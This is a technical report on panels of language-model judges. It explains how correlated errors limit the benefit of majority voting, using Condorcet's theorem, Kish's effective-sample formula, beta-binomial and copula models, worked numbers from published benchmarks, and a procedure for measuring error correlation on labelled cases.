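# Multi-family panels of AI judges: measuring correlated errors and choosing panel size

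## Judges, panels and why independent errors matter

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade, classify or compare outputs, most often those of other language models. Researchers adopted these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently. A single judge makes mistakes, some of them systematic. A common remedy is a panel, in which several judges grade the same case and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The hope is that the judges will err on different cases, so that the others outvote a judge that is wrong. Whether that works depends as much on how often the judges err together as on how often each one errs.

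### What a judge produces

The judge receives a prompt with instructions, the material to grade and sometimes a reference answer. It replies with text that a program turns into a verdict. The verdict is usually a class label, such as correct or incorrect, a preference for the better of two outputs, or a score for a single output, often from 1 to 5.

The judge prompt in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) contains seven worked examples, one of which asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. The reference answer is 310. The answer under review names Ludhiana, gives its area as 3,767 square kilometres, citing a government department's website, and adds that another source gives 310. The judge has to reply True or False, and the researchers marked this example True. A stricter grader could fairly have marked it False because the answer leads with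 the wrong number, and several judges could easily do the same at once.

A judge could also give a preference or a score in the same case. It would probably prefer an answer that simply gave 310 to this hedged one, and it might score the hedged answer a 3. The order of the two answers can sway a judge's preference, so researchers commonly run each pair in both orders.

Here, "true" refers to the gold label, the verdict that counts as correct for the case. Gold labels usually come from people or from an objective check, such as running a program against its tests, and they can be wrong too. Verga and colleagues had three annotators label every case in two of their datasets and took the majority verdict, but relied on a single annotator for three others.

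The simplest way to combine class labels is the same majority vote, in which the panel's verdict is the label that more than half the judges chose. Most panels mix families. A family is the set of models that one developer releases under one line, such as Claude from Anthropic or Qwen from Alibaba. Lineage is broader and includes a model's base weights, its training data, and any model from which its developer distilled it (distillation trains one model on the outputs of another). If a startup adapts Qwen's published weights and sells the result under its own name, the result is a new family that shares Qwen's lineage. A panel drawn from three families may therefore have fewer than three separate lineages.

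### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem that bears his name. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and goes with the majority. Suppose also that two conditions hold:

1. Each voter is better than chance, picking the correct option with the same probability *p*, where *p* is greater than 1/2.
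2. The voters are independent. Learning that one voter got a case wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one did.

Then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

Take three judges who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The probability that two particular judges are right and the third wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and since any of the three could be the odd one out, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.147 = 0.441. The majority is correct in both situations:

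P(majority correct) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Five such judges would reach 83.7% and nine would reach 90.1%. If errors were always independent, we could keep improving a panel by adding judges, without needing better ones.

Both conditions matter. When three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and each further pair of judges lowers that figure. The second condition, independence, is harder to check and does more damage when it fails. Three copies of a judge that is right 70% of the time all err on the same cases, so their majority is also right 70% of the time. A majority can even be less accurate than its members. If exactly two of three judges are wrong in 45% of cases and none are wrong in the rest, and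 the judges take equal turns being the one who is right, each judge is still right 70% of the time but the majority is right only 55% of the time. If no two judges ever miss the same case, the majority is always right. Each judge is 70% accurate in all three of these examples, so individual accuracies alone don't determine how accurate the panel is.

### How panels entered practice

Verga and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, are usually cited for panels of language-model judges. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring models for compliance, traces the move from single judges to panels through their work. Verga and colleagues acknowledged that Li, Patel and Du had already pooled several judges in 2023, though only large models and only on pairwise comparisons.

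In early 2024 the default judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. Verga and colleagues compared it with a panel of three smaller models from three families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All have long been superseded. The team tested the panel in three settings, using six datasets if HotpotQA is counted twice. The first was single-hop question answering, where one search is enough to find the answer, with questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The second was multi-hop question answering, where the model under test has to chain several searches, with questions from Bamboogle and HotpotQA. The third was Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a judge compares a model's reply with a baseline reply.

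On the question-answering sets, each judge marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. On Arena Hard, each judge gave a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores because three judges choosing among five scores often produce no majority. For comparison, they also ran each judge alone and a string match that checks whether the reference answer appears in the response.

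The table gives agreement with human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, single-hop | HotpotQA, multi-hop | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
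| String match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did wherever the two were compared. On three of the five sets, though, one of the panel's small models agreed with people slightly better than the whole panel did. It was not the same model each time, which is the best argument for the panel in these data, because someone who did not know in advance which judge suited the task would have lost little by using all three.

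GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered the panel's kappa from 0.763 to 0.699, and GPT-3.5, one of the panel's members, fell sharply to 0.509. If each side uses the prompt that suits it better, the panel still leads, but by 0.038 instead of 0.136.

The Arena Hard test compared each judge's ranking of nine chatbots with the ranking from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The panel's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the public ranking was 0.778, and GPT-4's was 0.667. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, the panel put four in the wrong order and GPT-4 put six. The panel did better, but two pairs is a small difference on which to base conclusions.

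The price probably persuaded people. Running all three panel members cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. This is the basis for the abstract's claim that the panel was "over seven times less expensive". The saving came from replacing a large model with small ones. A panel costs more than a single small judge and, according to the table above, often adds very little benefit.

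A follow-up later that year had a similar result. In *JudgeBlender*, Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) used three small open models from different families (Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) to rate a passage's relevance to a search query on a four-level scale. The best single model reached a kappa of 0.245 against human labels, while majority voting reached 0.254 to 0.262, depending on how the researchers broke ties. Each model also had its own prompt, so even this modest gain may not come from the mix of families.

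### Panels in published benchmarks

Several benchmarks now score with judges from more than one developer, but few take a majority vote. One example is FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's long answer sticks to a supplied document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, partly because judges tend to favour their own outputs. Each judge passes or fails every response, and the score is the average of the three pass rates. Averaging reduces a lenient judge's effect on the score, but the other two judges can't overrule it. On the 860 public prompts, the Gemini judge passed 90.2% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, the Claude judge 83.6% and the GPT-4o judge 76.0%. In a separate check on whether the response addressed the user's request at all, the benchmark disqualifies a response only when all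 three judges reject it.

The second version of the benchmark gives a rare look at how well working judges meet Condorcet's first condition. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, cut the panel to two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, after testing candidates on 320 responses with human labels. The two were right 75.9% and 71.6% of the time, not far from the 70% of the worked example. But people had rated 252 of those responses as grounded in the document, so a judge that passed everything would have scored 78.8%. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues published imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 caught 46. On exactly the cases the benchmark exists to find, then, one of its two judges was right slightly less than half the time. "Better than chance" has to hold for each kind of case, and an overall accuracy can hide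 a failure. (The team did choose its judges by a measure that gives both kinds equal weight, and these two came out on top.)

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three models to score responses to medical tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rated a response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the mean of the nine ratings. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43). However, the comparison used 56 responses, and the interval around the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury's agreement with clinicians could be much lower than that of another clinician.

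Practical problems sometimes limit which judges can serve on a panel. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averaged the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on a set of safety tests. The team had tried other judges, but some refused to grade harmful text. On one difficult batch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict only 72.8% of the time.

Some designers have considered a panel and decided against it. For a test of factual recall in the same FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro alone with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4. The rankings were the same, so they kept the single judge for simplicity. The more recent *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, offers evidence for and against using a single judge. Its three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, passed between 62.3% and 65.4% of the work on the same 1,000 tasks and mostly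 agreed on the order of the models. But the choice of judge mattered near the top, where scores are close. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

Extra judges cost money. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running Gemini 2.0 Flash on all 35 of their benchmarks cost at most $43, and that having the three-member jury grade its open-ended answers cost up to $772. That money would be well spent if each judge added an independent vote, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, but measured panels fall far short of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent ones. Choosing a panel size therefore requires working out how many judges are worth paying for when their errors overlap.

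## How error correlation caps the value of extra judges

The finding that nine judges are worth about two independent ones comes from a formula that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. Its only inputs are the number of judges and the average correlation between their errors. If that correlation stays the same, a panel can be worth only so many independent votes, however many judges it has. The formula does not give the share of cases the majority gets right. To calculate that, we also need to know or assume how errors bunch together across the whole panel.

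### The variance of an average

Start with each judge's error record, which has a 1 for every case the judge got wrong and a 0 for every case it got right. The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation between two such records. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes carry no information about the other's, and 1 if the two judges miss exactly the same cases. When both judges have the same error rate ε, φ determines how often they are wrong together:

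P(both wrong) = ε² + φε(1 − ε)

Two independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong on 9% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.4, both are wrong on 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17.4% of cases. When the first judge is wrong, the second is then also wrong 58% of the time.

Now average the records of k judges, case by case. The result for each case is the share of the panel that got it wrong. Suppose every record has the same variance σ², which is ε(1 − ε), and every pair of judges has the same φ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. Adding k records therefore gives k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of φσ². Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average:

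Var(average) = σ²[1/k + (1 − 1/k)φ]

The 1/k term comes from mistakes the judges make separately, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The other term comes from mistakes they share, and it rises towards φσ². Adding more judges cannot reduce the variance below φσ².

The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the panel's variance and solving for n gives the panel's effective votes:

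n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ.

| Number of judges | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| 25 | 4.31 | 2.36 | 1.62 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

Reducing the correlation between judges' errors can help more than adding judges. Three judges at φ = 0.2 are worth exactly as much as nine at φ = 0.4, and three at φ = 0.4 are worth as much as an unlimited panel at φ = 0.6.

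Correlations can also be negative, which pushes n_eff above k. In the earlier example where no two of the three judges ever missed the same case, φ is −0.43 and the three are worth 21 independent votes. The variance of an average can't be negative, so the average φ has a lower limit, which moves closer to zero as the panel grows. For nine judges, the limit is −1/8.

### Where the formula comes from

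Leslie Kish published the survey version in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Survey teams save on travel by interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood, but neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first. This clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by Kish's design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ is the correlation between people in the same cluster. With ten interviews per street and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so 1,000 interviews give about as much information as 690 independent ones. In a panel, each case corresponds to a street and the judges correspond to the neighbours.

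The ρ in Kish's formula is an average over pairs. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) derives the design effect from the variance of a sum, as above, and spells the symbol "roh" as a reminder of this. Peter Lynn and Siegfried Gabler (*Survey Methodology*, 2005) state that the formula requires every cluster to have the same number of observations and every observation to have the same weight. In the first round of the European Social Survey, for example, Norway's clusters averaged 18.7 interviews but varied so much in size that the formula needed 44.1 in place of that average. A panel has unequal cluster sizes when some judges refuse to grade some cases, and unequal weights when some votes count for more than others.

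Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler arrived at the same expression by studying expert advice. As Broomell and Budescu recount in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as J equally correlated experts. The answer is J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ], which is n_eff in different notation. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) offered a geometric intuition for the result and also called it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

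Broomell and Budescu also show that the formula is essentially equivalent to one that Robin Hogarth published in 1978. Hogarth studied how well the average of a group's forecasts correlates with the true outcome. If you divide that correlation by the correlation for a typical member and square the result, you get J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] again. In one of Broomell and Budescu's examples, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60 with one another. By the formula, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 uncorrelated forecasters, so the correlation with the outcome would be only about a quarter higher for their average than for a typical member.

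Hogarth's ρ is the correlation between forecasts, while Clemen and Winkler's ρ, like φ, is the correlation between errors. Good forecasters will agree because they are all close to the truth. Similarly, two judges who are each right 95% of the time will give the same verdict on most cases even if their errors are independent, in which case φ is 0. High agreement alone therefore does not show that judges are redundant.

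### When some pairs are closer than others

The derivation assumed that every pair of judges has the same φ. Real pairs differ, and the usual practice is to put the mean φ into the formula. This gives the exact variance of a plain average when the judges have equal error rates, because the variance depends on the covariances only through their sum. But the mean can hide a group of nearly identical judges within a panel.

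Suppose a panel has six judges, where three are identical copies of one model and the other three make errors independent of all the others'. Three of the fifteen pairs have φ = 1 and the rest have φ = 0, so the mean φ is 0.2 and n_eff is 3. The panel has four distinct judges, but a plain average does worse than four independent judges would because it gives the copied model half of the votes.

A check that does not rely on the mean uses the full table of correlations. Put every pairwise φ into a k × k matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and find its largest eigenvalue, λmax. (This is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the standardised error records can have when the squared weights add up to 1.) The second estimate of effective votes is

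n_eff (eigenvalue) = k / λmax

If all pairs have the same positive φ, then λmax is 1 + (k − 1)φ and the two estimates agree. If the pairs differ, the eigenvalue estimate is never higher than the estimate from the mean. For the six judges above, λmax is 3, so the eigenvalue estimate is 2, while the estimate from the mean is 3. Such a gap is a reason to look for a cluster of judges that err on the same items.

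The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* passes this check. Its λmax of 4.17 gives 2.16 effective votes, and its mean φ of 0.391 gives 2.18. Passing means that no group of judges stands far enough apart to make the mean misleading. Individual pairs can still differ, and in this panel their φ ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

### Effective votes do not give majority accuracy

Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, with a coin toss when they disagree, are right 70% of the time as a pair, no more often than one judge alone. If "2.18 effective votes" meant "as accurate as a vote between two independent judges", panels would therefore be pointless.

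n_eff describes how much the share of judges who are wrong varies from case to case. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, that share averages 30% regardless of panel size or φ. The majority is wrong when the share exceeds half. With nine independent judges, the share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so it rarely exceeds half. With φ = 0.4, the standard deviation is 31 points, and the share exceeds half much more often. But two panels with the same mean and spread can still have very different rates of majority error.

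In the earlier panel whose majority was less accurate than its members, for example, exactly two of the three judges were wrong on 45% of cases and none were wrong on the rest. The panel's φ of 0.29 and n_eff of 1.9 look better than the φ of 0.4 and n_eff of 1.67 in the table above, but its majority is right only 55% of the time.

With three judges we can see exactly what is missing. Write P₂ for the probability that a given pair of judges are both wrong, and P₃ for the probability that all three are. Adding up P₂ over the three pairs counts each case with exactly two errors once, and each case with three errors three times. Taking away the double-counting leaves

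P(majority wrong) = 3P₂ − 2P₃

The error rate and φ determine P₂ but not P₃. For judges who are wrong 30% of the time with φ = 0.4, P₂ is 0.174, and P₃ can be anywhere from 0.048 to 0.174. The table shows the two extremes and one value in between, for 1,000 cases.

| How the errors fall | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared errors are unanimous | 448 | 378 | 0 | 174 | 82.6% |
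| Beta-binomial model | 500 | 221 | 157 | 122 | 72.2% |
| Errors are never solitary | 574 | 0 | 378 | 48 | 57.4% |

In every row, each judge is right 70% of the time, every pair has φ = 0.4, and n_eff is 1.67. The majority vote's accuracy still varies by 25 percentage points across the rows, and in the top row it exceeds the 78.4% that three independent judges would reach.

The panel with the most unanimous errors does best because, for a fixed amount of pairwise overlap, the majority gets fewer cases wrong when shared errors are concentrated on cases that all three judges fail. The majority gets a case wrong whether two or three judges fail it, but a case that all three fail adds a shared error to all three pairs of judges, while a case that exactly two fail adds a shared error to only one pair.

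For larger panels, we also need to know how often four judges fail together, how often five do, and so on. If we have labelled cases and every judge's verdicts, we can count the wrong judges on each case and score the majority vote directly. A statistical model of the errors is useful when we want to predict how a panel that nobody has run yet will perform, or to find the panel size at which adding judges stops helping.

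### The beta-binomial model

The middle row of the table comes from a model that fills in the missing information by assuming that cases vary in difficulty. Each case has its own probability q that a judge gets it right, which is near 1 for easy cases and near 0 for misleading ones. The judges decide independently once q is fixed, but their errors are correlated across cases because they all face the same q on each case.

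The model assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, set its two parameters from the judges' accuracy p and their error correlation:

α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/φ − 1

(They write ρ for the correlation, but this report uses φ for correlations between right-or-wrong records.) For p = 0.7 and φ = 0.4, s is 1.5, α is 1.05 and β is 0.45. The curve rises from q = 0 to q = 1, steeply at the end, so most cases are fairly easy. But on about a quarter of all cases, q is below one half, which means a judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

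The chance that all three judges are right is the average of q³, which for a beta distribution is

α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)] = (1.05 × 2.05 × 3.05) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) = 0.500

The chance that exactly two are right is

3α(α + 1)β / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)] = (3 × 1.05 × 2.05 × 0.45) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) = 0.221

Together they make 72.2% before rounding. Independent judges of the same quality would reach 78.4%, so the correlation has removed about three quarters of the benefit of voting. Adding judges recovers very little of it:

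| Number of judges, each right 70% of the time | Independent | φ = 0.4, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74.6% |

The last figure is the share of cases with q above one half. A huge panel gets all of those cases right and the rest wrong. Adding judges shows more clearly which verdict judges of this kind tend to give on a case, but it can't correct that verdict when it is wrong.

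The beta curve is a convenient assumption, and real difficulty need not follow it. Yang and colleagues found that it predicted the accuracy of real juries to within two percentage points, but those juries were repeated samples from a single model.

### The Gaussian copula and its error floor

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a different assumption, which leads to a neat formula for the ceiling. They give each judge a hidden continuous score on each case, and the judge errs when its score falls below a threshold. The score of judge j is

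Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j

Here U is a component that all judges share, which we can think of as how easy the case is, and ξ_j is specific to judge j. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Setting the threshold to τ = Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, makes each judge wrong with probability ε. This method of joining separate error rates through correlated normal scores is called a Gaussian copula, and credit risk analysts have long used it.

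Here ρ is the latent correlation, the correlation between the judges' hidden scores. For positively correlated judges, it is usually much larger than φ. Reducing a continuous score to right or wrong discards information, so two judges whose scores move closely together can still fall on different sides of the threshold. The gap between ρ and φ is widest when errors are rare. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to φ = 0.41 for judges who are wrong half the time, 0.39 for those wrong 30% of the time and 0.27 for those wrong 5% of the time. In Turkmen and colleagues' dataset of film reviews, which the models classify with 91–96% accuracy, the average latent correlation is 0.90. For two judges with 6% error, that corresponds to a φ of about 0.63.

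We can estimate ρ by counting how often two judges are wrong together and solving for the latent correlation that would produce that rate, given their two thresholds. This is the tetrachoric correlation. It has no closed-form solution, but standard software computes it.

The ceiling then follows in a few steps. Fix the shared component at some value u. The judges' errors are now independent, and each judge is wrong with probability

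p(u) = Φ((τ − √ρ u) / √(1 − ρ))

In an unlimited panel, the share of wrong judges settles at exactly p(u). The majority is wrong when p(u) is above one half, which happens when u is below τ/√ρ. Since U is a standard normal variable, the probability of that is

Error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

The floor is close to 0 when ρ is close to 0, as in Condorcet's theorem, and close to ε when ρ is close to 1, in which case the whole panel is no better than one judge.

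Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other rule for combining the votes can beat this floor, but only under the model's assumptions. The model assumes that there are two equally common labels, that the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that their errors do not depend on which label is correct. A panel with one much more accurate judge can do better by relying on that judge.

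They also compared the copula with real errors, this time letting every pair of judges have its own latent correlation. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false statements and ran twelve models on them. The copula matched the pairwise errors, but this means little because they fitted it to those pairs. It also closely reproduced the distribution of how many models failed on the same statement, which is a better test because the fitting did not use those counts. However, the test used the same statements as the fitting.

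### The floor in a worked example

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had a mean error rate of 0.325 and a mean φ of 0.391. Here we treat them as nine equal judges with those values.

1. A pair of such judges is wrong together with probability 0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675 = 0.191.
2. The threshold is Φ⁻¹(0.325) = −0.454. Two normal scores both fall below −0.454 with probability 0.191 when their correlation is 0.591, so that is the latent correlation.
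3. The floor is Φ(−0.454 / √0.591) = Φ(−0.590) = 0.278.

An unlimited panel of these judges could therefore reach an accuracy of at most about 72.2%. The real panel reached 72.0%. Using φ instead of ρ in the ceiling formula would wrongly raise the ceiling to 76.6%, and using ρ (0.591) instead of φ in the formula for n_eff would wrongly reduce the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.57.

The panel had nine judges rather than an unlimited number. The next table shows the models' predictions for nine, including how often all nine would be right or all nine wrong.

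| Out of 1,000 cases | All nine right | All nine wrong | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent judges | 29 | 0 | 868 |
| Beta-binomial model | 288 | 47 | 709 |
| Gaussian copula | 283 | 50 | 712 |
| Observed | 290 | 51 | 720 |

Both models come close to the observed counts of unanimous verdicts using only an error rate and a correlation. Their predictions also agree, even though they describe difficulty differently. The 25-point range in the three-judge example shows what is possible in principle, but on this dataset the errors clustered in about the way that a smooth spread of difficulty would produce.

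The match in the last column deserves more caution because both models have two labels and this task had three. A judge had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With three labels, judges who are wrong can disagree with one another, so the correct label can win with four of the nine votes if the other five split three to two. For independent judges, the two-label calculation gives 86.8%, whereas the simulation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which kept all three labels, gives about 94%.

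The same applies to correlated judges. If the wrong votes had scattered evenly over the two wrong labels, the beta-binomial model would predict about 77% for the nine-judge panel and a ceiling of about 83% for an unlimited one. The observed 72.0% is close to the two-label prediction, which suggests that the judges who were wrong on a case mostly chose the same wrong label. The 72% ceiling therefore describes this panel fairly well on this task, but no one could have known that from φ and the error rate alone.

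## Measuring error correlation on labelled cases

Every formula in the previous section takes φ as given. To measure it, you run all the candidate judges on the same labelled cases and count how often each pair fails together. The calculation is simple, and most problems come from the cases. Wrong gold labels, or a mixture of easy and hard cases, can produce a sizeable φ between two unrelated judges.

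### The procedure

1. Draw cases at random from the work the panel will do. φ depends on the cases as well as on the judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 main cases, so the φ of 0.39 found there may not carry over to a task with clearer answers.
2. Get gold labels from a source that has nothing to do with the candidates. A benchmark called RewardBench 2 takes some of its labels from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, so a test of judges from those families would be partly circular. The nine-judge study used the original RewardBench for that reason.
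3. Run every candidate once on every case, with the prompt, settings and model version that the panel will use. It helps to run a few cases twice, because a judge that often contradicts itself can't correlate strongly with anything else. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, re-sent a random tenth of their material for this purpose.
4. Randomise the order of the answers. On RewardBench, all nine judges leaned towards the first answer even though the prompt warned them against it. If every judge sees the same order, that shared habit causes shared errors. If the order is drawn separately for each judge, the same habit causes errors on different cases. The measurement should copy whichever arrangement the real panel will have.
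5. Turn each judge's verdicts into an error record. Decide beforehand what to do with refusals and unreadable replies. Dropping them leaves each pair of judges with its own set of cases, and the table of correlations may then be mathematically inconsistent, which spoils the eigenvalue check.
6. Count the four possible outcomes for each pair of judges and compute φ.

Suppose judges A and B grade 1,000 cases:

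| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 605 | 95 | 700 |
| A wrong | 145 | 155 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Multiply the two counts on which the judges had the same result, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (605 × 155 − 95 × 145) / √(700 × 300 × 750 × 250) = 80,000 / 198,431 = 0.40

Independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on 75 cases. These two are both wrong on 155.

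Error consistency, a measure closely related to φ, is Cohen's kappa computed on the records of right and wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people. A and B are both right or both wrong on 76% of cases, against 60% expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.40. When the judges have equal error rates, error consistency equals φ. For that situation, Klein, Meven and colleagues prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that the value equals the share of cases on which one judge would have to copy the other, deciding independently on the rest, to produce the observed overlap. A φ of 0.4 therefore corresponds to copying on 40% of cases.

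Unequal error rates limit how high φ can be. If one judge is wrong on 30% of cases and another on 10%, φ can't exceed 0.51, even if the weaker judge is wrong on every case the stronger one gets wrong. A low φ between a strong judge and a weak one may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy.

### Measures for several labels and for scores

φ treats all wrong verdicts alike. If the task has three labels, A and B may have chosen the same wrong label on most of their 155 shared errors or on none of them and, as in the nine-judge example, this affects the vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured agreement when both judges err. If A and B chose the same wrong label on 110 of the 155 cases, their agreement is 71%.

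That figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. With m options, two judges who each pick a wrong option at random pick the same one with probability 1/(m − 1), which is one half for three labels and one third for four. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, where most questions had ten options, this baseline was 0.127. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so two judges with no common flaw would probably agree more often than the baseline. The measure also doesn't reflect how often both judges err. Two judges who are both wrong on only three of 1,000 cases, but give the same wrong label each time, score 100%.

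Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, uses the probability that each judge gives to each option. For every case, multiply the two judges' probabilities for the same option and add up the products over the options. Then average over the cases. The expected agreement is

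c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × [average of 1/(m − 1)]

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the judges give to the correct option. The first term is chance agreement on the correct option, and the second is chance agreement on a wrong one.

If a judge returns only a verdict, its chosen option gets probability 1. A and B then agree on 715 cases, 605 where both are right and 110 where both choose the same wrong label, so c_obs is 0.715. With three labels, c_exp is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 × ½ = 0.5625, and CAPA is 0.35. CAPA would be 0.45 if A and B had chosen the same wrong label on all 155 shared errors, and 0.10 if they had chosen different wrong labels on all of them. φ is 0.40 in all three scenarios. With only two labels and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

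Comparing probabilities rather than verdicts helps when judges are nearly undecided. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability 49–51 and 51–49. Their verdicts are opposite, although their probabilities hardly differ. A drawback is that even two identical judges have a CAPA below 1 unless they are certain of every verdict.

Scores need a different measure, because if the human rating is 4, a judge's 3 is a smaller mistake than a 1. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these residuals across models. A correlation ignores constant offsets, so two judges who both score one point too low on average could still have a residual correlation of 0. On six of the seven rating tasks that Rao and Callison-Burch studied,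 all the language-model judges did score lower on average than the human raters. Reports should therefore give the average residual alongside the correlation.

| Measure | When it fits | Value for independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Votes that are right or wrong | 0 |
| Agreement when both err | Checking whether wrong votes gather on one option | 1/(m − 1), if wrong options are equally tempting |
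| CAPA | Comparing how alike judges are when there are several options | 0 |
| Correlation of residuals | Scores | 0 |

The formula for effective votes (n_eff) uses φ for a panel that votes and the correlation of residuals for a panel that averages scores. It does not apply to the other two measures, which describe similarity.

### Why agreement does not measure shared error

The rate at which judges agree is a poor substitute for gold labels, because accurate judges agree often even when their errors are independent. On a two-label task, two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases.

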